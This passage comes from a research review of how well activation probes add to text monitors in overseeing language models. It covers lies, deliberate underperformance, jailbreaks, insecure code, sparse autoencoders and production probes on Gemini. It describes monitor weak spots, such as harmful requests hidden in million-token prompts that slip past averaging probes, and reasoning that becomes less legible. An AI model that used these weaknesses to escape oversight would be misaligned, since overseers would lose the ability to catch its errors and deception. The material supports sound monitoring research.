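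The last figure is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each winner after seeing its test score. On one of the ten sets, which tests whether models lie under pressure about facts they know, the original probe scored 0.374, worse than chance, and the best alternative scored 0.697. However, all these gains are over another probe, so they don't show that any of the probes would improve a text monitor.

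A probe can fail to transfer even when the activations contain the information it needs. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-play scenarios with Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on deliberate underperformance, where it scored 0.606. A probe trained on examples of underperformance scored 0.869. An overseer without examples of the behaviour that matters may be unable to train the second probe.

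### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes to detect conversations in which a model's reply could lead to serious harm, including medical questions and attempts to hurt others. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B and had an average AUROC above 0.91. Monitors based on language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters performed similarly but required about a million times as much computation. When both methods flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best text monitor caught 55%.

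When the probe was unsure, the study averaged its score with a text monitor's. For several small and mid-sized monitors, this combination beat both the probe alone and the monitor alone, so the probe added something to them. The combination did not beat the strongest monitor, Llama-3.3-70B prompted to judge the conversation. However, a plain average weights the two scores equally even if one is weaker, so a fitted combination might still have shown a small gain.

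Even the gains over smaller monitors may not come from a different kind of information, since a second text monitor might have helped as much as the probe. GPT-4o labelled conversations as high-stakes by reading them, so a good enough reader could match those labels without activations. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether internal access reveals any dangerous state that text cannot.

Training the probe on some conversations from the test domains raised its AUROC above that of the strongest prompted monitor, but the researchers did not give the text monitors the same training. The probe also reacted to single words. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed "emergency".

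### Insecure code

Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, used language models to review code that someone else had written. For each of five models, Wiryadi trained a linear probe on Python functions with and without four common types of security flaw. The test used 147 real vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by programmers changing one function. The probe had to score the vulnerable function higher than its fixed version. Both versions do the same job in nearly the same code, so the probe cannot tell them apart by topic.

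The baseline was the same model's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the function was vulnerable. The table gives the percentage of pairs each method ranked correctly.

| Model | After written reasoning | With examples | Question alone | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-Small | 53.1 | 45.6 | 48.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 55.5 | 56.5 | 49.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 56.2 | 49.3 | 50.3 | 63.4 |
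| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 57.8 | 44.5 | 43.8 | 61.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 44.7 | 35.4 | 33.6 | 60.8 |

The probe did better in every comparison, but its lead over the probabilities taken after written reasoning was significant only for DeepSeek. The models' written verdicts were nearly useless because they were the same for both functions in 72% to 97% of pairs.

The DeepSeek result shows how comparing a probe with a prompted score can mislead, since only the probe learned from labelled code. When asked directly, DeepSeek ranked only 33.6% of pairs correctly, so reversing its scores would have ranked 66.4% correctly, more than the probe did. A baseline fitted to labelled code could learn that reversal, which would help if the pattern held on new code. The study also lacks a classifier trained on the words or length of the same functions. Security fixes often add a check, so the vulnerable function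 may usually be the shorter one. The reviewers were also fairly small models, and a team that can send its code to a much stronger one would need to know whether the probe adds to that model's review.

### Reading the chain of thought

Written reasoning is useful to a text monitor, but a prompted monitor doesn't extract all the information in it. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built nine tasks that involve making predictions from a model's reasoning. On six of them, the best method trained on labelled examples beat GPT-5.2 prompted to read the same reasoning. The trained methods included several kinds of probe and a TF-IDF classifier, which counts words and gives more weight to rarer ones.

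In one task, the monitor reads part of Qwen3-32B's reasoning and predicts whether the reasoning will end within the next 100 tokens. The researchers resampled the continuation 50 times from each point and kept only points where at least 45 continuations had the same outcome. They also balanced the two classes by length, since long reasoning is more likely to be near its end. Probes trained on other subjects had AUROCs above 0.90 on mathematical puzzles, while the GPT-5.2 monitors did worse than chance.

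GPT-5.2 failed partly because it was biased towards answering "yes". The study scores its main tasks by multiplying the share of positive cases caught by the share of negative cases passed, so a coin flip gets 0.25. When trained and tested on different subjects, the monitors that gave confidence ratings predicted an imminent stop in 93% of cases, although one occurred in half. A monitor that predicts a stop that often can pass at most 14% of the negative cases, so its score can't exceed 0.14 even if it catches every positive case.

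TF-IDF does not use activations, so its success shows that a good part of the useful information was in the words. A probe may beat a prompted monitor because it was trained on labelled examples. To show that activations help, adding the probe would have to improve a baseline that combines the prompted monitor with TF-IDF. The researchers report each method separately, so their study also compares methods without testing them in combination, although it includes the baselines that such a test would need.

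### What a proper test would include

The procedure is the same as for wrong answers, but the right baseline and test cases depend on the target.

| Target | Baseline to fit first | Cases to include |
|---|---|---|
| Lies that the transcript reveals | The best affordable reader of the full transcript, including any reasoning | Honest conversations about deception, fiction and role play |
| Lies that it cannot reveal | "Yes" and "no" probabilities on follow-up questions, and an estimate of what the model knows | The same reply from models for which it is true and false |
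| High-stakes or harmful requests | A text monitor trained on the same examples as the probe | Conversations labelled by people or by what happened next |
| Insecure code | A strong reviewer's score, a word-count classifier and the function's length | Vulnerable functions and their fixes, with new types of flaw |
| What the model will do next | Prompted and trained text monitors, and the subject area | Repeated continuations from the same point, in new scenarios |

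Every baseline should also include ordinary output confidence, even where it is likely to contribute little.

McKenzie and colleagues come closest to a full test for high-stakes conversations. They would only need to replace the average with fitted weights and train both monitors on the same examples. For lies, EleutherAI could isolate the probe's contribution by running its method with the self-assessment but without the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues have the best data for a full test, since they scored many of the same agent steps with probes, text monitors and the model's own follow-up probabilities. A logistic regression on those scores, fitted on some scenarios and tested on others, would measure how much the probes add to the other scores without running any model again.

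## Do sparse autoencoders add anything to an ordinary probe?

Researchers can use the same test to compare two internal methods. Many have trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a list of features that people can interpret more easily. A probe trained on those features takes more compute than an ordinary probe, so to justify the extra compute, it should add information that the ordinary probe doesn't provide.

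### From activations to features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from learned directions:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction for feature i, zᵢ is how active that feature is, and b is a constant vector. Researchers train the network on unlabelled text to make ĥ close to h while keeping few features active. For example, if b is zero and the directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the vector (3, 4) is either 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. Training favours the latter because it uses only one feature. A language model can then describe each feature, for example as "mentions of living rooms", based on the texts that activate it most.

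A sparse autoencoder's features never contain more information than the activations, and usually contain less because the reconstruction is imperfect, but they could make that information easier to use. If one feature already matches what the monitor is meant to detect, a probe trained on the features might find it from a few labelled examples, whereas an ordinary probe has to fit thousands of weights.

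### A toolkit with and without autoencoders

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested for this advantage on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They used Gemma 2 9B's activations at the last token of each text. For the autoencoder probes, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. For the ordinary probes, they used five methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, all trained on the original activations.

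For each task, they chose the method with the highest AUROC on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then added the autoencoder probes to the toolkit and chose again:

Toolkit gain = test AUROC of the best method with autoencoders − test AUROC of the best method without them

This tests incremental validity because it measures what autoencoders add for someone who already has the ordinary probes. The gain can be negative. If an autoencoder probe scores 0.91 on validation data and 0.87 on test data, and the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 and 0.89, choosing the probe with the higher validation score lowers the test score by 0.02.

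The method fails when the validation data do not resemble the test data, so the researchers compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression for noisy labels and distribution shift.

| Setting | What varied | Comparison | Result for autoencoder probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ample, balanced data | – | Toolkit | Chosen in 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight average loss |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Toolkit | No meaningful gain at any size |
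| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% positive cases | Toolkit | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
| Label noise | Up to half the labels flipped | Direct | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Distribution shift | 8 datasets with altered test texts | Direct | Often worse |

With very few training examples, several methods often tied with perfect validation scores, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the autoencoder. The scarce-data result is therefore closer to a direct comparison than it appears in the table. On Llama 3.1 8B, they again found no average gain in the first four settings.

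One task shows how an autoencoder probe can fail under distribution shift. A single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUROC of 0.99, but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts. The feature responded to the English phrase but not to the French one.

The toolkit test keeps only one method per task instead of combining methods as a fused model does, so a monitor like probe B in the earlier example of 100 answers would fail it. Kantamneni and colleagues showed that autoencoder probes are rarely the best single choice, but a logistic regression on the scores of the autoencoder and ordinary probes might still have shown a small gain.

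A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, also objected to using the same layer for every task. An ordinary probe can combine many weak signals at a poor layer, while a probe limited to a few features needs a layer where the concept is concentrated. Someone replied that this does favour ordinary probes somewhat, but doubted that it made a big difference.

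Experiments with artificial data suggest that the problem lies partly in the autoencoders. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates activations from known features, so researchers can check exactly which ones an autoencoder finds. Ordinary probes detected 4,096 of these features with an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best autoencoder reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. The probes had an expected advantage because they were given labels for each feature, which the autoencoder did not have during training. Noisy labels might explain such a gap on real text, but they can't explain it here, where the features are known.

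### Reading every token

A single mention of a weapon in a long conversation may leave little trace at the last token. Autoencoder features make it easy to use the whole text through max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value across all tokens. Max-pooling works poorly on the original activations, because a single number in an activation vector rarely means anything by itself.

With max-pooling, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still reading only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then gave them a way to read the whole text too, by training a probe that learns which tokens to attend to:

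Score = Σₜ aₜ(hₜ·v), where aₜ = exp(hₜ·q) / Σₛ exp(hₛ·q)

The vector q determines how much weight each token gets, and v determines what the probe detects at each token. Adding this attention probe to the toolkit lowered the autoencoders' win rate to 8.7%. The paper describes a sample of 60 datasets, but the three percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the drop from 19.6% to 8.7% may amount to five datasets. Even so, most of the apparent advantage disappeared once both methods could use the same tokens.

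### Asking a question before probing

Tillman and Mossing (2025) obtained better results for autoencoders in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They worked at OpenAI with a version of GPT-4o and trained monitors to detect harassment, violence, wrong answers to factual questions, and positive film reviews.

They also tested prompted probing, which adds a question to the end of a text, such as whether it contains violence, and runs the model on the result. A linear probe is then applied to the activations at the last token, just before the model would answer "Yes" or "No". The question makes the model more likely to gather the relevant information at that token.

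Prompted probes beat plain last-token probes, most clearly when there were few labelled examples. Max-pooled autoencoder probes also beat plain probes at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers, and roughly matched prompted probes when labels were plentiful. On film reviews with few labels, the autoencoder probes did worse than plain probes. The last token seems to summarise a review's sentiment, so pooling over the other tokens mostly added noise.

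The methods have very different costs.

| Method | Preparation | Extra work for each text |
|---|---|---|
| Plain probe | Labelled examples | Almost none |
| Autoencoder probe | Labelled examples, and an autoencoder trained on 136 billion tokens of general text and 7.7 billion of chat | Computing about 1,000 selected features at every token |
| Prompted probe | Labelled examples | Another run of the model over the text and question |
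| The model's own "Yes" or "No" | None | The same extra run |

A prompted monitor that looks for several kinds of harm can process the text once and then run only the short question for each kind. Similarly, an autoencoder can be trained once and used for many monitors. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing if an overseer has enough compute for the extra run, and autoencoder probes if not.

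That second recommendation depends on a weak baseline. They compared autoencoders that read every token with ordinary probes that read only the last one. They did not test an attention probe, the baseline against which the autoencoders' advantage shrank in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues. However, *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, warns against attributing every disagreement between such studies to pooling, because the studies also differ in features, classifiers and baselines.

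Autoencoder probes also transferred less reliably. Tillman and Mossing trained monitors for harassment and violence on English texts and tested them on other languages, then repeated this with two conversation formats. In two of the four cases, autoencoder probes did worse on new texts than plain probes that had performed equally well on familiar ones. Prompted probes matched or beat plain probes in all four.

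The obvious output-side baseline for the prompted probe is the difference between the model's logits for "Yes" and "No". Tillman and Mossing fitted a classifier to this difference and the probe's score together, which is close to a fused model. The classifier did not substantially outperform the better of the two alone. On wrong answers, the probes were much better than the logits, so they added information beyond the model's verdict. But the baseline did not include the log-probability of the original answer. Tillman and Mossing also kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or in none, so a probe could do well by recognising hard questions.

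### Harmful requests and lies

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind expected autoencoders to help with unfamiliar jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They reasoned that a probe built on a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns in the training data. In work published in 2025, they trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise harmful requests, then tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

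The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features did fit it and passed a test on similar data, but were distinctly worse on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations. This lowered AUROC by about 0.002 on familiar data and by 0.039 to 0.048 on the new data, so the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar requests. Autoencoders also partly obscure the per-token signal that Carmichael measured. But an ordinary probe already scored 0.999, so no other method could improve on it much. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what autoencoders lose than of what they might add on a harder task.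 After these and similar results, the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

Results from 2026 on deception point the same way but are weak evidence. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained matching probes on the activations and autoencoder features of Gemma 2 27B, using 1,000 examples from a dataset of lies. They then tested the probes on four other kinds of deception.

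| Test set | Activations | Autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of a user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| Choosing wrong answers in harmful contexts | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

These are AUROCs for logistic regression. Both kinds of probe failed on three of the four sets, so small differences between them mean little. When the researchers trained probes on half of each test set and tested them on the other half, both kinds averaged about 0.77. The autoencoder seems to have kept most of the usable signal without improving it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* does not report a model that combines the two.

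*Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025), by the interpretability company Goodfire, is the clearest counterexample. Goodfire built monitors for the Japanese firm Rakuten to find names, addresses and other personal details in users' messages. It trained them on artificial messages to protect users' privacy, then tested them on real ones. Autoencoder probes found more of the personal details than ordinary probes or attention probes did.

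Goodfire suggests that its results differ from earlier ones because its training and test data differed more, its autoencoder had fewer features, and much of the text was Japanese. On English text alone, autoencoder probes did not beat ordinary ones. Autoencoders can therefore improve on ordinary probes in some conditions, but a small language model that Goodfire fine-tuned to do the same task from the text matched the autoencoder probes at finding exact details and beat them on partial matches.

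### Discovering problems and explaining flags

Training a probe requires labels for a concept that researchers already know they want to detect. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that the negative results all concern known concepts, and that autoencoders are better suited to finding unknown ones, such as a bias nobody has thought to test for. An autoencoder probe might also help a reviewer understand an alarm, because it has few active features. With enough training data, Tillman and Mossing built a competitive harassment monitor using only ten features.

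There is some evidence for the first use. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that an autoencoder feature for question marks separated harmless requests from harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before training the final probes, so the ordinary probe's success may be partly due to the autoencoder.

Ordinary probes can also reveal some of the dataset flaws that sparse autoencoders find. Kantamneni and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that separated human from AI-written text mainly by punctuation, because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop. When they ran an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it also responded most to punctuation. In a follow-up post, Kantamneni and Engels say that the autoencoder made such flaws considerably easier to find, and that their ordinary method might miss a flaw that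 was only the second or third most important pattern.

Directions in a model's activations can be described in plain language without a sparse autoencoder. Yoo and Skapars used principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, which take little compute to find. A language model described 100 of them and judged which were likely to matter beyond the training data. Restricting a deception probe to the 19 best-rated components raised its AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports that hid insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on deliberate underperformance.

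A convincing description also doesn't show that the autoencoder learned anything. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had some parts fixed at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and the trained ones 0.90. On causal editing, which changes a model's behaviour by altering features, the random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72.

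To test the claim about discovery, researchers could plant different flaws in many datasets or models and give teams a fixed time to find them. Some teams would have a trained autoencoder, and others would have a partly random autoencoder, principal components with descriptions, or an ordinary probe with the texts that activate it most. The score should count the flaws found and the false leads. Kantamneni and Engels suggest a benchmark of this kind, with many interpretability tasks and limited time.

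Testing whether autoencoder explanations help reviewers requires a separate experiment. Every reviewer would judge a mixture of correct and false alarms, with the text and probe score shown for each. One group would also see the active features with their descriptions, and another would see features from a partly random autoencoder. If the explanations help, the first group should make more correct decisions in the same time, even though the probe's AUROC is identical for everyone.

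## When does a gain change what an overseer can do?

A monitor can become more useful to an overseer without its AUROC changing, and a rise in AUROC can bring no benefit. An overseer can act on only some cases, so the value of a gain depends on which cases the monitor ranks higher, what the overseer does with them, and the downsides of doing so. Employers and doctors faced this problem with their own tests and developed ways to calculate the value of a gain.

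### What a better test is worth to an employer

In 1939 Harold Taylor and James Russell published tables that convert a hiring test's validity into the share of new employees who are satisfactory. The result also depends on the base rate (the share of all applicants who would be satisfactory) and the selection ratio (the share the employer hires). The tables assume that scores and performance are normally distributed and that the employer hires the top scorers. The table below uses the same model to show the effect of raising validity from 0.3 to 0.4.

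| Base rate | Share hired | Satisfactory hires, validity 0.3 | Satisfactory hires, validity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 71% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% | 63% |
| 50% | 90% | 52% | 53% |
| 90% | 10% | 97% | 98% |
| 1% | 10% | 3.1% | 4.1% |

The better test helps most in the first row. It makes little difference to an employer who hires nearly everyone, or whose applicants are nearly all satisfactory. The last row is the closest to monitoring for rare errors. In that row, the share of hires who are satisfactory rises by one percentage point, which means a third more satisfactory hires for the same number of places. An overseer with a fixed number of reviews would likewise find a third more errors.

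Taylor and Russell's tables treat all satisfactory employees as equally valuable. Hubert Brogden, and later Cronbach and Gleser, put a price on performance:

ΔU = N · T · r · SD_y · z̄ − C

ΔU is the gain over hiring at random, N is the number of people hired, T is how many years they stay and r is the test's validity. SD_y is the standard deviation of the yearly value of employees' work, z̄ is the average standardised score of those hired, and C is the cost of testing. Replacing r with the rise in validity and C with the extra cost gives the value of an improvement.

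Suppose SD_y is $20,000 and an employer hires 10 of 100 applicants, which makes z̄ about 1.755. Raising validity from 0.50 to 0.52 is worth 10 × 0.02 × $20,000 × 1.755, or about $7,000 a year. A new test would pay for itself within a year if it cost $50 per applicant, but not if it cost $100. If SD_y were $2,000, the same rise in validity would be worth about $700.

### Net benefit and decision curves

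Doctors usually have to decide whether to act on each patient, not how to fill a fixed number of places. Vickers and Elkin proposed a measure for such decisions in *Decision curve analysis* (2006), because measures of accuracy don't address clinical consequences. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives the formula in counts:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p_t / (1 − p_t)

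TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among n patients. The threshold probability, p_t, is the lowest risk at which the doctor would act. If L is the loss from treating a healthy patient and P is the profit from treating a sick one, *Decision curve analysis revisited* shows p_t = L / (L + P). For a monitor, if a wasted review costs $10 and catching an error is worth $190 after paying for the review, the threshold for reviewing an output is a 5% risk of error.

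*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) uses the example of men who may need a prostate biopsy, 10% of whom have high-grade cancer. A hypothetical test catches 40% of these cancers and wrongly flags 10% of the other men. Among 100 men, it finds four cancers and leads to nine unnecessary biopsies. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies to find one cancer has a threshold of 10%, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found. The net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09 × 1/9 = 0.03, equivalent to finding three cancers per 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies. Doing a biopsy on every man, or on none, has a net benefit of zero.

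A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, because doctors and patients weigh false positives and false negatives differently. Unlike AUROC, net benefit depends on calibration. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every prediction a model makes by 10. The ranking stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk would hear that it was 4% and probably decline a biopsy he needs.

### 100,000 answers and 500 reviews

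Suppose a model gives 100,000 answers, 1% of them contain harmful errors, and the overseer's staff can review 500. Even a perfect monitor could direct reviewers to only half of the 1,000 errors. The AUROCs of the baseline and the second fused model below are Li and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions. We assume that these AUROCs hold for rarer errors and that the scores are normally distributed with equal variance.

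| Ranking | AUROC | Errors among the top 500 | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.500 | 5 | 0.5% |
| Output-side baseline | 0.769 | 58 | 5.8% |
| Fused, probe helps only low in the ranking | 0.809 | 58 | 5.8% |
| Fused, probe helps throughout the ranking | 0.808 | 80 | 8.0% |
| Fused, probe helps only near the top | 0.771 | 108 | 10.8% |

In the third row, the probe identifies 10,000 correct answers that the baseline had ranked in the middle of the list, each above 400 errors. Moving them to the bottom fixes the order of 4 million of the 99 million pairs of a wrong and a right answer, which raises AUROC by 0.04. None of those answers was in the top 500, so the overseer still reviews the same 500 answers.

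In the last row, the probe moves 50 errors that the baseline ranked just too low into the top 500, each past about 4,500 correct answers. This corrects only 225,000 pairs and raises AUROC by about 0.002, yet the overseer catches nearly twice as many errors. A tiny gain like the one on Qwen's identifiers could therefore be useful or useless, and AUROC can't show which. Researchers should report how many errors each model catches within the number of answers the overseer can review. This count also falls when the probe pushes errors out of the top 500, which exclusive catch doesn't measure.

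An overseer can review every answer above a threshold instead of a fixed number of answers. The next table gives decision curves under this policy for the baseline and for the fused model that helps throughout the ranking, assuming both are well calibrated. Net benefit is the number of errors caught per 100,000 answers, minus a penalty for wasted reviews.

| Threshold | Wasted reviews that one catch is worth | Answers reviewed, baseline | Answers reviewed, fused | Net benefit, baseline | Net benefit, fused |
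|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 1,880 | 2,720 | 51 | 102 |
| 10% | 9 | 270 | 600 | 11 | 34 |
| 20% | 4 | 20 | 85 | 1 | 7 |

At a threshold of 10%, the baseline flags only 270 answers for review, so nearly half of the staff's capacity of 500 would go unused. The fused model, which adds the probe, flags more than 500. At 5%, both models flag far more than 500. Limiting each to its top 500 reduces net benefit to 35 for the baseline and 58 for the fused model, so adding the probe is worth as much as catching 23 more errors.

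That gain does not yet account for the burden of running the monitor. To include it, Vickers and colleagues ask how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. They call the reciprocal of that number test harm and subtract it from net benefit. If an overseer would resample at most 10,000 answers to find one error, the test harm of resampling is 10 errors per 100,000 answers. A resampling method that matched the probe's gain of 23 would then have a gain of only 13 after subtracting test harm. The overseer might be willing to run a probe on 10 million answers to find one error, which would make the probe's test harm negligible.

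### Cost, timing and screening

Probes need little extra computation because the model has already computed the activations to answer. A linear probe adds one multiplication for each number in the activation vector, whereas a language-model monitor has to process the whole text again. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a comparably capable monitor could double the cost of running the model. This argument applies to developers, who have the activations, but an outside auditor would first have to get access to them or run the model.

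A probe can also flag a problem before the model writes anything. The overseer can then refuse the request, send it to a stronger model or take several samples, instead of withdrawing an answer that a user may have read. To help predict wrong answers, the probe still has to improve on first-token entropy. For harmful requests, a text monitor could also read the prompt, but waiting for its result would delay every reply. A probe is useful there because it is faster, even if it detects nothing that a careful reader would miss.

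Probes take little compute, so they can also screen cases for a monitor that takes more. Suppose a language model can check 5,000 of the 100,000 answers before people review the final 500. Under the same assumptions, the baseline's top 5,000 contain 266 errors and the fused model's contain 329, so adding the probe sends the language model 63 more errors. But the language model cannot catch errors ranked below the top 5,000.

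Most published tests use a much higher share of positive cases than an overseer would meet. In McKenzie and colleagues' balanced test sets, half of the conversations were high-stakes. Their best probe caught 43% of these with a false-alarm rate of 1%, so about 98% of its alarms would be correct in such a set. If only 1% of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the same probe would raise 430 correct alarms and 990 false ones, so only 30% would be correct. That is too many false alarms to block users automatically, but a second monitor would have to check only 1,420 conversations instead of 100,000.

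### Probes in Gemini

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These probes read activations from a middle layer at every token of the prompt. The team trained them on 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short. Their findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

The researchers scored each monitor by a weighted average of its error rates on nine test sets. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. Like a threshold probability, these weights determine how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack. If one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, that number would be about 100.

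| Monitor | Weighted error | Attacks missed in long prompts | Attacks missed in multi-turn conversations | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 6% | 14% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 13% | 21% | 0.2% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 3% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe | 3.53% | 88% | 36% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 55% | 27% | 0.2% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 99% | 63% | 0.5% |

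The selected probe came close to the two larger language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The paper says that another version outperformed all the language models, but in its results that version has an error of 2.50%, higher than both Flash and Pro. The comparison also favours the probes in one respect, because they were trained on labelled prompts while the language models received only instructions.

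The simpler probes failed on much longer prompts of up to about a million tokens, in which the researchers hid harmful requests among whole code repositories. The linear probe averages its score over all the tokens, so one harmful sentence hardly changes the result. The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. Taking the highest score risks false alarms, because a long harmless prompt has many places where one could occur. One probe that takes the maximum over single tokens missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts.

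Training on long prompts also solved the problem, reducing the attention probe's misses from 88% to 1%, but it made training 22 times as expensive. A test with short prompts would not have revealed the problem, because the attention probe missed 10% of attacks there and the selected probe missed 9%. A probe's measured gain can therefore disappear when users start sending a different kind of input, so developers need to repeat the test on the inputs they receive.

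Kramár and colleagues also combined the selected probe with language models. The probe decides alone when its score is very low or very high, and sends the prompts in between to Flash. This cascade made fewer weighted errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. (The paper's main results put the share of prompts sent to Flash at 8%, and its appendix at about 3%.)

If the improvement is real, the probe must be correcting some of Flash's mistakes, which would be a rare demonstration that a probe adds to a strong text monitor. But the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, and the researchers traced the cost curve by trying different thresholds on the test data. The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better detection. Lower cost could still increase detection in practice if it lets a developer check every prompt instead of a sample.

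### If written reasoning becomes less informative

Many text monitors depend on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected. Written reasoning is becoming less dependable, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that other methods cannot yet fully replace it.

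OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) describes the same trend. It found that better pretraining improves a model's ability to solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

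If later models write down less of their reasoning, internal monitors become more attractive, but they could also look better than they are. A probe's conditional gain could rise only because the text monitor got worse. The gain rose in a similar way when Li and colleagues removed signals from their baseline. Developers who compare generations of models should therefore track how many cases the fused model catches at a fixed number of reviews, as well as the gain.

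Probes may also become harder to train if models write out less of their reasoning. Researchers often use written reasoning to work out what a model was doing. Cooney and colleagues, for example, kept only trained lies that the model's reasoning revealed. With less reasoning, researchers would have fewer reliable labels for training a probe and for noticing when it stops working. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are still poorly understood.
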